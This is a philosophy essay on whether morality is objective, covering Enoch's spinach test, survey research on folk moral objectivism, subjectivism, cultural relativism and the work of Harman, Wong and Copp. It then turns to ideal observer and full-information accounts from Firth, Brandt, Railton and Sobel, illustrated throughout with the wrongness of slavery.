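Dasgupta makes a similar argument about the phrase "independent of us". To say that a truth doesn't depend on thinkers, we have to draw a line between thinkers and the rest of the world. If that line is only one we happen to draw, then a truth's "independence" also reflects us. Dasgupta doesn't believe in basic normative facts, so he concludes that nothing is objective in this demanding sense, not even physics.

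Dasgupta's argument concerns objectivity in general, but it would also apply to wrongness. Suppose slavery is wrong whatever anyone thinks. Another community might sort acts by a different concept, one that doesn't apply to slavery, and never say anything false. A realist will want to say that this community is thinking about the wrong thing. If Dasgupta is right, the realist needs a basic normative fact to support that claim.

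The argument also causes trouble for anyone who thinks that *all* normative facts depend on attitudes. They would have to say that the rightness of concepts does too, and so, like Dasgupta, give up full objectivity even for electrons. Someone who makes this claim only about morality can avoid that result. Dasgupta keeps a thinner notion of objectivity, on which an objective judgement reflects the world rather than us, as we ordinarily draw that line. This is enough for the dispute between Firth and the realist, who can draw the line in the same place and still disagree about whether an observer's reactions make slavery wrong.

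Dasgupta counts Korsgaard's view as subjective, even though nobody could escape the requirements it describes. On her view, normative judgements are true because of what it is to be a free agent who acts for reasons, so their truth still reflects the agent. If she is right, morality passes the tests of sameness and authority but fails the test of priority.

### The spinach test

Enoch thinks nearly everyone already treats morality as objective, including people who call themselves relativists. His best-known argument for this starts with a joke he borrows from Korsgaard. A child says he is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. The joke works because spinach is yucky for him only as long as he dislikes it, yet he still counts it as yucky when he imagines liking it.

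A woman might say she is glad she wasn't born in the Middle Ages, because she would have falsely believed that the earth is at the centre of the universe. Her remark isn't funny, because it makes sense. In Enoch's moral version, a man is glad he grew up in the late twentieth century, because in the eighteenth he would have accepted slavery and racism, which are wrong. His remark isn't funny either. Enoch concludes that we think of the wrongness of slavery as we think of astronomy, not as we think of the taste of spinach.

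He also asks what it feels like to disagree about a moral question. To him, arguing about abortion feels like arguing about whether people are warming the climate, and nothing like arguing about whether dark chocolate is better than milk chocolate.

These are good reasons to think that people expect stability and sameness. They don't show that people expect priority, because the joke about slavery would be no funnier if Firth were right. An ideal observer's reaction to slavery doesn't depend on the century you grew up in, so you could sensibly be glad to live at a time when more people share it. Enoch infers that moral truths must hold independently of what we think or feel, but Firth can agree if "we" means actual people. Enoch acknowledges that many philosophers who deny that moral facts are response-independent still want to pass his tests.

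### What people say in experiments

Enoch can only predict that his readers will react as he does. Psychologists have asked people directly, though many of their respondents were American students.

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste. The students said whether each was true, false or "an opinion or attitude". In a second experiment, 76 students, five of them from a seminary, said whether there could be a correct answer as to whether each statement was true. Their answers depended heavily on the topic:

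| Statement | Called it true | Said there could be a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is bad | 61% | 83% |
| Conscious racial discrimination is wrong | 54% | 79% |
| Giving anonymously to charity is good | 36% | 51% |
| Assisted death is permissible | 8% | 17% |
| Abortion is permissible | 2% | 22% |
| Driving through a red light is wrong | 80% | 86% |

Only 9 of the 76 students gave the same answer for all eight ethical statements.

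Goodwin and Darley then told each student that somebody else disagreed with statements on which the student had a strong view. The student could reply that the other person was surely mistaken, that neither of them need be mistaken, or that the student might be mistaken. A response counted as fully objective if the student thought both that there was a correct answer and that someone was mistaken. In the second experiment, 107 of the 152 responses about ethics (70%) were fully objective. On a scale from 1 to 3, ethical statements averaged 2.60, close to factual statements at 2.70 and well above conventions at 1.97 and tastes at 1.43.

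The students may have seen abortion as a moral issue and still not treated it as objective. In a 2013 study that Hopster describes, Jennifer Wright and colleagues let participants decide for themselves which issues were moral. Most classed first-trimester abortion as moral, but they treated it as objective in only about 15% of cases, compared with 60 to 85% for robbing a bank to pay for a holiday.

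People's answers also depend on who is disagreeing. For *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Sarkissian, Park and colleagues asked 223 students in New York about a man who kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and another who stabs a passer-by to test a new knife. In each case a classmate thinks the act wrong and a second judge thinks it permissible. The students rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong. The average was 5.4 when the second judge was another student at their college, 4.4 when he belonged to an imaginary Amazonian warrior tribe, and 3.2 when he was an extraterrestrial who cared only about increasing the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The results were broadly similar among 151 students in Singapore.

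The students were less relativist about factual disagreements than about moral ones. In a further study at Duke University, 88 students considered disagreements between a classmate and a member of the tribe. When the two disagreed about whether Napoleon rode into battle on a horse or flew in by helicopter, or whether pasta grows on trees, the students' agreement that one of them must be wrong averaged 5.5. It averaged 3.3 for moral disagreements, such as one about robbing the Red Cross to pay for a second holiday.

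Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, offer a less exciting explanation. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), who find it convincing, report in *Signaling (in)tolerance* that the 2021 study found evidence that participants assume people from distant cultures don't fully understand the acts in question. A being with no interest in love or friendship may not grasp what it is to kill a child. If participants think this, they may excuse the extraterrestrial's judgement without thinking it true.

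Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, tried to make sure participants understood the question. They first explained the difference between a moral claim, such as "eating meat is wrong", and a claim about the nature of morality, then tested whether participants could tell the two apart and repeated the explanation to those who couldn't. Participants then chose among descriptions of the main philosophical positions, and among metaphors, such as moral facts as discoveries, cultural inventions or illusions. Most denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that moral truth depends both on their own moral beliefs and on the prevailing beliefs in their culture.

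These results fit badly with Enoch's claim that almost everyone is an objectivist. But what people say about the nature of morality may partly reflect how they want to come across. In experiments by Moss and colleagues, participants saw relativists as more tolerant and empathic than objectivists, and objectivists as more morally serious. When asked to answer in whatever way would impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them, participants shifted their answers accordingly. But simply telling them that such a person would evaluate them made no difference. So people know what their answers would signal, but it isn't clear how often this changes what they say.

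### Whether "can both be right?" measures belief in objectivity

Much of this research asks participants whether two people who disagree can both be right. That question is about whether moral facts are the same for everyone, and a person can believe they are without believing that they are independent of attitudes. Someone who accepts Firth's theory will say that either the slaveholder or the abolitionist is mistaken, and the experimenter will count her as an objectivist. Someone who thinks that duties vary by caste, whatever anyone believes, may say that two people from different castes are both right about what one ought to do, and the experimenter will count him as a relativist.

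Pölzler and Wright list ten problems with earlier studies. Some studies didn't offer an answer for people who think all moral claims are false, or that moral claims don't state facts. People may also answer a different question from the one they were asked. For example, a student who says that the man who approves of the stabbing "must be wrong" may only be condemning the stabbing, and one who says that neither side need be mistaken about abortion may just be unsure which side is.

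The original experimenters anticipated some of this. Goodwin and Darley point out that their students agreed strongly with some statements about taste without treating them as objective, so the students weren't just reporting confidence. Among the ethical statements, however, students who agreed more strongly also tended to give more objectivist answers. Sarkissian and colleagues worried that students might take "wrong" to mean "unreasonable", so in another study they asked some students whether one of the beliefs must be incorrect and others whether one of the two people must lack a good reason for his belief. For moral disagreements with a member of the tribe, average agreement was 2.9 that one belief must be incorrect and 4.4 that one person must lack a good reason. The students seem to have been answering a question about truth. But it is odd to think both that the two beliefs may well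 be correct and that one of the people probably has no good reason for his, and a participant who says this may not have a settled view about moral truth.

Goodwin and Darley also asked students whether there could be a correct answer about particular acts. Slightly more students said there could be one about driving through a red light than about robbing a bank. Goodwin and Darley treat traffic rules as essentially arbitrary, though important to follow once somebody has set them. People evidently think there can be correct answers about rules that we made up, so "there is a correct answer" can't mean the same as "the answer doesn't depend on us".

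Pölzler and Wright's design is better, but it also leaves out some positions. In the task where participants chose a theory, the attitude-dependent options made moral facts depend on what an individual or a majority *actually* thinks. No option made them depend on what an informed and impartial judge would think. Another option was that an act is wrong only if God forbids it. Pölzler and Wright class this as a form of realism, but on the definitions most philosophers in this debate use, it looks attitude-dependent, since God's will makes the act wrong. Goodwin and Darley's results have the same problem. The 12 students who based their ethics on a divine being, and who doubted or denied that anything could be right or wrong without God, averaged 2.95 out of 3, the most objectivist score of any group in the study. Yet some of them may have thought that morality depends entirely on a single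 mind.

### What the findings can settle

The experiments matter to philosophers mainly because of what Pölzler and Wright call the presumptive argument. The argument is that it seems to ordinary people that there are objective moral truths, so we should believe in them unless we find a good reason not to. If it doesn't seem that way to most people, the argument's premise is false. Realism could still be true, because realists have other arguments and because most people could be wrong. *The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism* (2019) concludes only that the findings put pressure on arguments for moral realism.

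Error theorists also need ordinary speakers to presuppose objective moral facts. Otherwise, the lack of such facts doesn't make those speakers' claims false.

Even if Enoch is right about what people assume, that doesn't show that morality is objective, as he acknowledges. Many religious believers would pass his tests, he says, since they are glad to have grown up in the true faith and think its doctrines would still be true if they had stopped believing them. Passing the tests shows what the world would have to be like for their beliefs to be true, but not that any of them are true.

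Professional philosophers have thought harder about the question than most experimental participants, and they lean towards realism. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers Survey of academic philosophers, about 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 26% anti-realism. The survey didn't define either term, so the 62% may include modest realists who think moral facts depend on what an idealised judge would endorse.

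Firth's account fails the priority test, but how much that matters depends partly on whether people ever expected morality to pass it. If they only want whole societies to be capable of moral error, moral truth to be the same for everyone, and slavery to stay wrong however popular it becomes, an attitude-dependent account might give them everything they want.

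## Choosing whose attitudes count: one person's or a society's

The simplest attitude-dependent accounts use the attitudes people already have, without correcting them. According to simple subjectivism, "slavery is wrong" is true if the speaker disapproves of slavery. According to cultural relativism, the sentence is true if a society's moral code forbids slavery.

Both views draw support from the variety of moral codes. As a CUNY textbook notes, cultures differ over homosexuality, polygamy and slavery. We should expect such differences if attitudes make the moral facts and people mostly pick up their attitudes from those around them. But realists can explain the differences too, since some of the people who disagree may be wrong. Some differences are also shallower than they look. As Harman (1978) notes in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, drivers in England and France ought to keep to different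 sides of the road, but the same rule, that people should follow local law and custom, covers both.

### One person's attitudes

Simple subjectivism explains why moral judgements tend to motivate people. If calling an act wrong means that you are against it, you will usually avoid it. The view also explains how people can have moral knowledge, because they generally know what they disapprove of.

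The problem with counting only the speaker's own attitudes is that a sincere speaker can hardly be wrong. A slaveholder who says that slavery is permissible would be reporting that he doesn't disapprove of it, which is true. Nobis (2025) adds in an introductory essay, *That's Subjective*, that moral questions would always be easy, since we could answer them by checking our feelings.

Subjectivists can partly reply that people can be wrong about their own preferences and values. Lance Bush makes this point in a critique that Nobis reprinted and answered in *Comments on Lance Bush's "A Critique of Nathan Nobis's Subjectivism Entry"*. The man in *Green Eggs and Ham*, for example, insists he doesn't like the dish until he tries it. Some people defend eating meat by saying that animals are less intelligent than we are, but would be horrified by a farm for humans no more intelligent than those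 animals. Choosing whom to marry is also hard, even though it depends on your own values.

So moral questions can be hard for a subjectivist, but the only mistakes possible on this theory are about the facts or about oneself. A slaveholder who knows exactly what happens on his plantation, and knows his own mind, makes neither kind. The theory therefore implies that he isn't mistaken, even though he is the person we most want to call mistaken.

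### Whether the textbook refutations hit their target

Nobis defines subjectivism as the view that an act is right for a person to do if that person approves of doing it. His main objection is that, on this view, someone who approved of assaulting innocent people for fun would do nothing wrong by assaulting them, and neither would a school shooter who sincerely thought his shooting was fine.

Bush replied within a week that this refutes only one kind of subjectivism. On the *agent* version, whether an act is wrong depends on the attitudes of the person acting. On the *speaker* version, which philosophers also call appraiser relativism, it depends on the attitudes of the person judging. Suppose an abolitionist says that a slaveholder is acting wrongly. Her claim is false on the agent version, because he approves of what he is doing, but true on the speaker version, because she disapproves.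 The blogger travistalks, in *Objections To Subjectivism Are Terrible*, also accuses professional philosophers of confusing the two versions. He imagines a man with a flamethrower who believes he has a moral duty to burn travistalks alive. A speaker subjectivist can consistently say that the man is acting wrongly, and stop him.

Bush dislikes the agent version as much as Nobis does, and thinks it would even make it wrong to stop someone who approved of torturing babies from doing so. That doesn't follow, because on the agent version my own attitudes determine whether *I* may intervene. But it is still bizarre that I could be right to stop him from doing something that isn't wrong.

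Nobis answers that he was writing about what ordinary people mean when they say "that's subjective!", and that an endnote set aside more sophisticated views. He adds that no ordinary person has heard of the distinction between agents and appraisers. Bush cites Pölzler and Wright's survey, in which individual subjectivism was the second most popular position, with 25% of the sample. Participants could choose a description on which different things can be right or wrong for each person and the individual determines the moral facts, which fits the agent version well. The survey therefore supports Nobis's choice of target but casts doubt on his claim that probably nobody really accepts it. Bush suspects that most of these participants would abandon the view if they saw its implications, which Nobis's essay was meant to show students.

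Nobis's argument succeeds against a view that some of his students probably hold. It doesn't show that morality is objective, though he writes as if that were the only alternative. As Bush points out, expressivists and ideal observer theorists reject both the view Nobis attacks and the claim that moral facts are independent of attitudes.

The speaker version lets the abolitionist condemn the slaveholder, but it also makes the slaveholder's reply, "slavery is permissible", true when he says it. Travistalks accepts the parallel result for "the Holocaust was good". In his view, it means only that a person who approves of the Holocaust approves of it, and nobody has to share the approval. He is right that nothing more follows, but people who say that a Nazi is mistaken don't mean that he has misreported his attitudes. It is also unclear whether the abolitionist and the slaveholder still disagree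 if each is only describing their own attitudes.

Travistalks thinks that critics misread subjectivism as a theory of which acts are right, when it is only a theory of what people are doing when they call acts right. Sepielli, in *More on Relativism*, doubts that these two kinds of theory can be separated so neatly. Relativists hold that nothing is right independently of some standard, and utilitarians hold that nothing is right independently of its effects on well-being. Sepielli sees no fundamental difference between these claims. If he is right, we can judge subjectivism as we judge utilitarianism, by asking whether it correctly identifies what makes acts wrong. *Why I am so wise, why I am so clever*, a short online note, argues that even when subjectivists reach the right verdicts, they make morality about the wrong things. Slavery seems wrong because of what slaveholders do to people,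 and the abolitionist's disapproval seems to be a response to that.

### A society's code

Some truths hold by convention, such as that it is rude to spit in public. A CCCOnline textbook suggests that morality might be a very serious kind of politeness. This would also fit morality's function, because people who live together need shared rules about violence, property and promises, and couldn't rely on one another if everyone had a private set. Cultural relativism also leaves more room for error than simple subjectivism does, since a thief can be wrong about stealing even if his society can't be.

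Many people like relativism because it seems to support tolerance. The argument goes like this:

1. Each society's code is right for its own members.
2. No standard outside these codes makes one better than another.
3. So every society ought to tolerate the practices of the others.

The conclusion doesn't follow. If relativism is true, the "ought" in step 3 holds only for societies whose codes require tolerance. A society whose code commands its members to convert their neighbours by force would be right, by that code, to do so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* reports that critics accuse relativists of denying that there are universal norms and then treating tolerance as one. A relativist can avoid the inconsistency by saying that she values tolerance because her own code does. But then relativism doesn't support her tolerance, and her intolerant neighbour can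 accept relativism just as easily.

The reformer in the slaveholding society is a harder problem, since she is wrong about slavery by definition if the code permits it. The distinction between speakers and agents doesn't help her, because she and the slaveholders belong to the same society. She might still be right if the code contains deeper principles that conflict with slavery. If her neighbours believe that nobody may take what another person has earned, she can argue that they are violating their own code. Many real reformers have argued this way. But this argument works only where the existing code happens to contain the right principles, and a society could support slavery consistently.

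Moral progress becomes mere change for the same reason. Suppose the society abolishes slavery and its code comes to forbid it. This was an improvement by the new code but a decline by the old one. A relativist can call it progress by her society's current standards, but if the society brought slavery back and came to approve of it again, its members could call that progress by their current standards too.

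### Which society counts

Most people belong to several groups. Suppose Anna wants a divorce. Most people in her nation approve of divorce in cases like hers, but most members of her church condemn it. To say whether divorce would be wrong for Anna, a cultural relativist needs a rule for choosing between the groups.

| Rule | Verdict | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The largest group counts | Permissible | If size matters, humanity as a whole should outrank her nation |
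| The most united group counts | Wrong | A sect of ten people who all agreed would outrank both |
| Any group she belongs to can forbid an act | Wrong | One group might forbid a divorce that another requires |
| The group she identifies with most counts | Depends on Anna | Her own attitudes now choose the code |

The last rule is probably the most appealing, but it brings cultural relativism close to subjectivism, since Anna could change what is right for her by changing her loyalties. The relativist could instead say that divorce is permissible relative to the nation and wrong relative to the church. Harman compares moral claims to claims about who is tall, which are also relative to a group. This position may be coherent, but it doesn't answer Anna's question of whether to get divorced.

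### Agreements and limits

Philosophers who defend relativism rarely rely on majority opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) lists Gilbert Harman and David Wong among relativism's prominent defenders, and Harman calls it "quite implausible" that an act is wrong whenever some person or group thinks so.

In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), Harman argues that morality arises when people reach an implicit agreement about how to treat one another. To say that someone ought not to have done something is to judge him by such an agreement. According to the encyclopedia entry *Harman, Gilbert (1938–)*, he thinks a moral demand applies to a person only if the person accepts it, or rejects it only out of ignorance. This gives Harman a good answer to the question of authority, because a demand can motivate someone who accepts it. It also allows for error, since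 a person can misunderstand the facts or what he has agreed to.

Harman considers and rejects the objection that his relativism depends on a universal moral principle. According to the objection, if each person is subject only to the principles he accepts, then everyone seems subject to the principle "act on the principles you accept". A relativist can reply that a demand may apply to someone because of a fact about reasons, such as Williams's claim that they depend on what a person already cares about, and that this fact isn't itself a demand.

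One drawback of Harman's answer to the question of authority is that it exempts a slaveholder from any demand to free his slaves if he understands everything about slavery and still rejects that demand. We can't say that he ought to free them, but we can still call him cruel, because Harman's thesis covers only judgements about what a person ought to do or was wrong to do. His view also faces the membership problem. If the agreement is among slaveholders only, it may not protect the people they own. If the enslaved are parties to it because they obey under threat, force can help to create moral truths.

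Wong adds limits on which moralities can be true, and a group can't remove these limits by agreement. *Relativism and pluralism in moral epistemology* (Wong 2018) defends a modest relativism on which more than one morality can be true, and rejects the extreme view that all are equally justified. For Wong, a morality isn't true if it серves its functions badly. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023), he says these functions are to promote cooperation between people and coherence among each person's motives. He thinks traditions that stress community and traditions that stress individual autonomy can both serve them.

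*Natural Moralities*, an earlier book by Wong, explains how the limits work. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wong thinks self-interest is so deep-seated in human beings that any adequate morality must require people to return good for good. It must also help people develop the ability to set priorities and act on them, which depends partly on self-esteem. The norms a group accepts determine which of its members' moral claims are true, but only within these limits. A code that treats some people as property would presumably fall outside them, so the reformer could be right even if nearly everyone disagreed with her.

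Wong also has a better basis for tolerance than the argument from relativism. He thinks every adequate morality should value accommodation, which means living peacefully with people whose morality differs from one's own. That would give even an intolerant society a reason to change.

Within Wong's limits, the group still decides which values are correct, so dissenters still have a problem. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reviewer imagines a few Confucian families in the largely individualistic United States. Some of their values are mistaken by American norms but correct by Confucian ones. Wong doesn't explain which norms apply when a person's groups conflict. If the answer depends on each person's mix of groups, his view comes close to the subjectivism he wants to avoid. The reviewer considers whether a fair procedure, such as open discussion followed by majority rule, could settle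 the conflict, but people don't usually hold their values because a procedure produced them.

The reviewer also asks whether we need several true moralities. A single morality could require different things in different circumstances, as the rule about driving does. Wong replies that circumstances don't explain all the differences, because groups that share the same basic values can rank them differently. A universalist, who believes in one true morality, could still say that this morality permits either ranking.

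### A code that nobody has to accept

David Copp goes further than Wong and allows that an entire society can be wrong about its own morality. On his original theory, a moral code is justified for a society if and only if the society would be rational to choose it over any other as its shared code. Theft is wrong if the justified code prohibits theft. Copp stresses in *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?* that nobody has to actually make this choice. The justified code is the one that would best serve the society's needs and non-moral values. He leaves out the society's moral values, so its approval of slavery does not help justify slavery.

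In Copp's example, the members of a society firmly believe that birth control is wrong, but the code that would best meet the society's needs permits it, so they are all mistaken. A reformer who disagrees with them is right even before she persuades anyone, and if the society comes to agree with her, it has made progress rather than merely changed.

On this theory, wrongness is still relative to a society, much as weight is relative to a gravitational field. But Copp thinks all societies have the same needs, so those in similar circumstances would generally be rational to choose similar codes. Whether any rule is justified for every society is an empirical question, though he finds it plausible that some are. Copp argues in *Does Moral Theory Need the Concept of Society?* (1997) that his relativism still allows some acts to be wrong without qualification.

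To condemn slavery on this theory, one has to show that it prevents a society from meeting its needs. Copp thinks a society can't meet its own needs unless it enables its members to meet theirs, so the case against slavery is strong if the enslaved are members and weaker if they aren't. He allows that outsiders might matter morally in their own right, but how much this protects them depends on which code turns out to be best. He also separates whether it is rational to be moral from what morality requires. A slaveholder who cares only about his estate may therefore be doing wrong without being irrational.

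Copp later accepted a suggestion by the philosopher David Braybrooke and dropped rational choice from the theory. In the revised version, a code is justified if having it would enable the society to meet its needs and further its non-moral values better than the alternatives would. Copp thinks societies mostly have no non-moral values, so whether a code is justified depends almost entirely on the society's needs. He calls himself a realist, and he seems close to being one even in the narrow sense, because almost nothing in the revised theory depends on what anyone endorses. He can say that the reformer is right and everyone else is wrong, but only by giving up the idea that approval makes moral facts. A philosopher who wants to keep that idea and still side with the reformer will have to appeal to attitudes that the reformer's neighbours don't yet have.

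## Correcting attitudes: full information, impartiality and ideal observers

People often want things they wouldn't want if they knew more. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that the marriage would be unhappy. He also imagines having no desire for pineapple because he has never tasted it, though he would love it. If what is good for people depends on what they want, it seems to depend on what they would want if they understood their options.

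Idealisation means replacing people's actual attitudes with those they would have under improved conditions. A slaveholder who knows his own mind perfectly can then still be mistaken about slavery, because he would disapprove of it if he knew more or had nothing to gain from it. His whole society can be mistaken for the same reason. Critics doubt that anyone who thinks attitudes determine the moral facts is entitled to correct those attitudes.

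### Four designs

An account of this kind must specify a judge, the conditions the judge is in, and the response that counts. The best-known versions are Firth's, Richard Brandt's, Peter Railton's in *Moral Realism* (1986) and David Lewis's in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989).

| | Judge and conditions | Response | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firth** | Any observer who is omniscient about non-moral facts, omnipercipient, disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal | A moral reaction, such as disapproval | Whether an act is right or wrong |
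| **Brandt** | The person herself, after repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts | The desires she then has | What it is rational for her to want |
| **Railton** | The person herself, with full information, unlimited imagination and no errors in working out means to ends | What she would want her actual self to want | What is good for her, morality aside |
| **Lewis** | "We", with the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance | Valuing | What is a value |

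An encyclopedia entry hosted by EPFL lists Firth's six conditions for an ideal observer. Four of them are omnipercipience, disinterestedness, dispassionateness and consistency. An omnipercipient observer can imagine everything vividly, including what each act would be like for everyone it affects. She is disinterested, so she doesn't favour herself or her friends, and dispassionate, so anger or love towards particular people doesn't sway her. She is also consistent, so she reacts the same way to similar cases.

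The condition that the ideal observer is "otherwise normal" matters because knowledge and detachment wouldn't by themselves make anyone disapprove of anything. Benevolence isn't one of her required traits, so if she recoils from cruelty, it is because normal people do when ignorance and self-interest don't interfere.

Firth admitted that any plausible description of such an observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe objects that we couldn't know how the observer would react or see why those reactions should bind us. He prefers the "impartial spectator" of the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith. On Smith's account, we learn to see ourselves through other people's eyes, notice that real onlookers are often biased or ill-informed, and so imagine one who is neither. This spectator needs to know only what the case requires.

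In a 1979 book, Brandt proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, which involves no observer. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as she can and at moments when they bear on what she wants. Her desire is rational if it would survive this process or arise from it. For example, a smoker's desire for a cigarette is irrational if repeatedly picturing what it does to her lungs would remove the desire, but rational if the desire would remain, even if her friends think it foolish.

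Railton holds that what is good for a person depends on what a fully informed version of him would want to want if he were about to take that person's place. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances, would want to want clear fluids if he were about to be in Lonnie's position, so they are good for Lonnie. Railton doesn't appeal directly to what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself, because an informed self has different needs. Lonnie-Plus has no use for more information, for instance, though Lonnie may need some badly.

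Railton also denies that the adviser's wish makes fluids good for Lonnie. He compares the adviser to a physicist who knows everything relevant about a sample of uranium and gives some rate of decay a probability of one fifth. She gives that estimate because it is the actual probability, and her estimate doesn't make it so. Similarly, facts about Lonnie's constitution and circumstances make the fluids good for him and explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. But the facts that determine Lonnie's good include his existing tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, so his good still depends on what he is disposed to want. Sobel counts Railton's account among the influential subjective ones.

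Lewis starts from the schema that a thing of the right kind is a value if and only if we would tend to value it in ideal conditions. He thinks that to value something is to desire to desire it, so an addict who wishes he didn't crave a drug desires it without valuing it. He takes the ideal conditions to be those in which we imagine the thing as fully as possible, and "we" to be the speaker and people like him.

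### From a person's good to right and wrong

Of these four designs, only Firth's is directly about morality. What is good for me, or what I have reason to want, is a different question from what I may do to other people. In the symposium where Lewis's paper appeared, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), Michael Smith remarks that Lewis analyses value in general and that a theory of rightness would have to be derived from that analysis.

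Railton explicitly extends his account of a person's good to moral rightness. In his view, an act is morally right to the extent that people would rationally approve of it if they had full and vivid information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. No amount of information about my own good would give me this equal weighting, so Railton has to add it. He also adds a way of comparing interests across people. He suggests asking whether it would matter more to me to have one interest satisfied if I were Ann than to have another satisfied if I were Bill, and he assumes that well-informed people would mostly give the same answer.

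Without these additions, his account would be a poor guide to morality. He accepts that repugnant things may be good for some people, given their makeup. He would rather call cruelty morally bad than insist that it could never be part of anyone's good. He also accepts that a rational person may have no reason to do what is right, so his theory fails the authority test.

Brandt also needed a further step to get from rational desires to wrongness. In his 1979 book, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by the moral code that fully rational people would support for a society they expected to live in. Rational desires are used only to choose the code. In his 1959 book, he had used something closer to Firth's observer as a standard for moral judgements.

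### The slaveholder before two judges

Suppose a slaveholder believes that the people he owns feel little for their children and are better off on his plantation. He also wants to keep his income. Under Railton's account of a person's good, the fully informed adviser knows that both beliefs are false. If the slaveholder cares about the people he owns, the adviser will want him to free them. But if he cares only about his income, the adviser may simply want him to run the plantation more profitably and watch for signs of revolt. Owning slaves could then be good for him. It is still wrong by Railton's moral standard, mainly because that standard counts each enslaved person's interest in being free as much as the owner's interest in his income, and the enslaved people far outnumber him.

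Firth's observer knows the same facts but has no personal stake in slavery. She can imagine a slave auction as a child being sold would experience it. If she has normal human sympathies, she will presumably disapprove, whatever the slaveholder wants.

As an example of how far normal sympathies could go, Ben-Moshe offers John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. In a 1788 essay, Newton rejected the claim that Africans were savages without finer feelings. He had lived among them and had often slept in a house full of trade goods with only a mat for a door, which he wouldn't have risked in London. He imagined what captives went through who had never seen the sea and feared that their buyers would eat them. This is roughly the combination of knowledge and sympathy that Smith's spectator has. But Newton must have known much of this while he was still carrying slaves,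 and Ben-Moshe allows that religious conversion may explain part of his change of mind. His case shows that information and sympathy can lead a slaver to condemn slavery, but also that someone can have much of the information for years without doing so.

### Whether anyone could be fully informed

These accounts assume that there is a fact about what a fully informed person would want. In a 1988 article on Brandt, David Velleman objected that the same facts can be presented in different ways. A smoker might read a table of death rates, look at photographs of diseased lungs or watch a film about a dying patient. Each may affect her desire to smoke differently, and the facts don't determine which presentation is right. Choosing the most vivid one doesn't help much, because a film can vividly show the dying patient or the pleasure of smoking.

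In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) concentrates on what it takes to compare whole lives. Suppose a judge has to compare life in a closed religious community with a life of travel. She could learn about both from reports, but these may leave out what each life is like for the person living it. She could live one after the other, but once she has travelled, she can't experience the closed life as someone who has known nothing else. Or she could lose her memory after each life and recover all the memories at the end. But she may have judged the lives differently while living them, and it isn't clear why the opinion she forms at the end, when she remembers the convictions she held in each life, should override her earlier ones.

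Connie Rosati makes a related objection about character. Norlin (1995), reviewing her work, illustrates it with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Appreciating either life normally requires being a certain sort of person. Anyone who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she might have no personality left with which to prefer one. Don Loeb worries, more practically, that it could take many lifetimes to learn enough and that new information might keep changing the verdict. If we stop at the science of the person's own day, what is good for her will depend implausibly on when she was born.

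*Against utilitarianism*, a summary of this debate by the online writer Gwern, reports two replies to Sobel's argument, both from academic theses. Anton Tupa denies that a judge has to live a life in order to assess it, because he doubts that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. Stephen Campbell would have the judge compare lives two at a time and accept a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise, as we do with flavours of ice cream. Gwern's own view is that Sobel's argument requires a judge who never errs, and fails without that requirement.

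That diagnosis is too quick. A judge can misremember what a life was like, but if her informed preference makes one life better than another, she can't get the ranking slightly wrong, because no ranking exists independently of her preference. Anyone who says she can err about value itself is again treating her as detecting a value that doesn't depend on her preference. Campbell's tolerance for imprecision is more defensible if it means that some lives have no exact ranking.

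Alternatively, Norlin suggests requiring only that a person know all she is capable of knowing. This standard avoids positing an impossible judge, and it would let Lonnie learn that he is dehydrated. But it demands less of people with little imagination, so a slaveholder who can't picture himself in anyone else's position might already meet it.

### When the order of experience matters

Even a judge who can have every relevant experience has to have them in some order. Suppose Maria is choosing between monastic life and nursing, and spends a year in a silent monastery and a year on an emergency ward. If she starts in the monastery, she finds the ward frantic and ends up preferring monastic life. If she starts on the ward, she finds the monastery idle and ends up preferring nursing. Either way, she finishes with the same facts and the same two years of experience. She also considers a life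 of compulsive gambling, and ranks it last in both cases.

| Claim about what is good for Maria | A before B | B before A | Verdict if both orders count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better than C | Yes | Yes | True |
| C is better than B | No | No | False |
| A is better than B | Yes | No | Indeterminate |

A claim is true here if it holds on every acceptable order of experience, false if it holds on none, and indeterminate if it holds on some but not others. A claim can be indeterminate even if Maria knows exactly what each order would do to her and has nothing further to find out. Indeterminacy is also different from A and B being equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly better monastery would be better than the ward. Here, she might still prefer the ward whenever she had B first.

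One could remove the indeterminacy by requiring that A come first, but that requirement would need a justification, and someone who thinks the procedure makes the answer right can't justify it by saying that it gives the right answer. One could also say that A is better relative to one order and B relative to the other, but this leaves Maria with no advice. The number of possible orders also grows quickly with the number of experiences, reaching 3,628,800 for ten.

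Railton saw the problem, and argues in a footnote that we can often say how a small change in belief would change someone's desires, and that many small changes might add up to full information. He calls it a big "if" whether the order of the changes affects the desires the person ends up with. He also notes that as people's beliefs become more alike, their desires tend to as well, which gives some hope that different orders would lead to similar desires.

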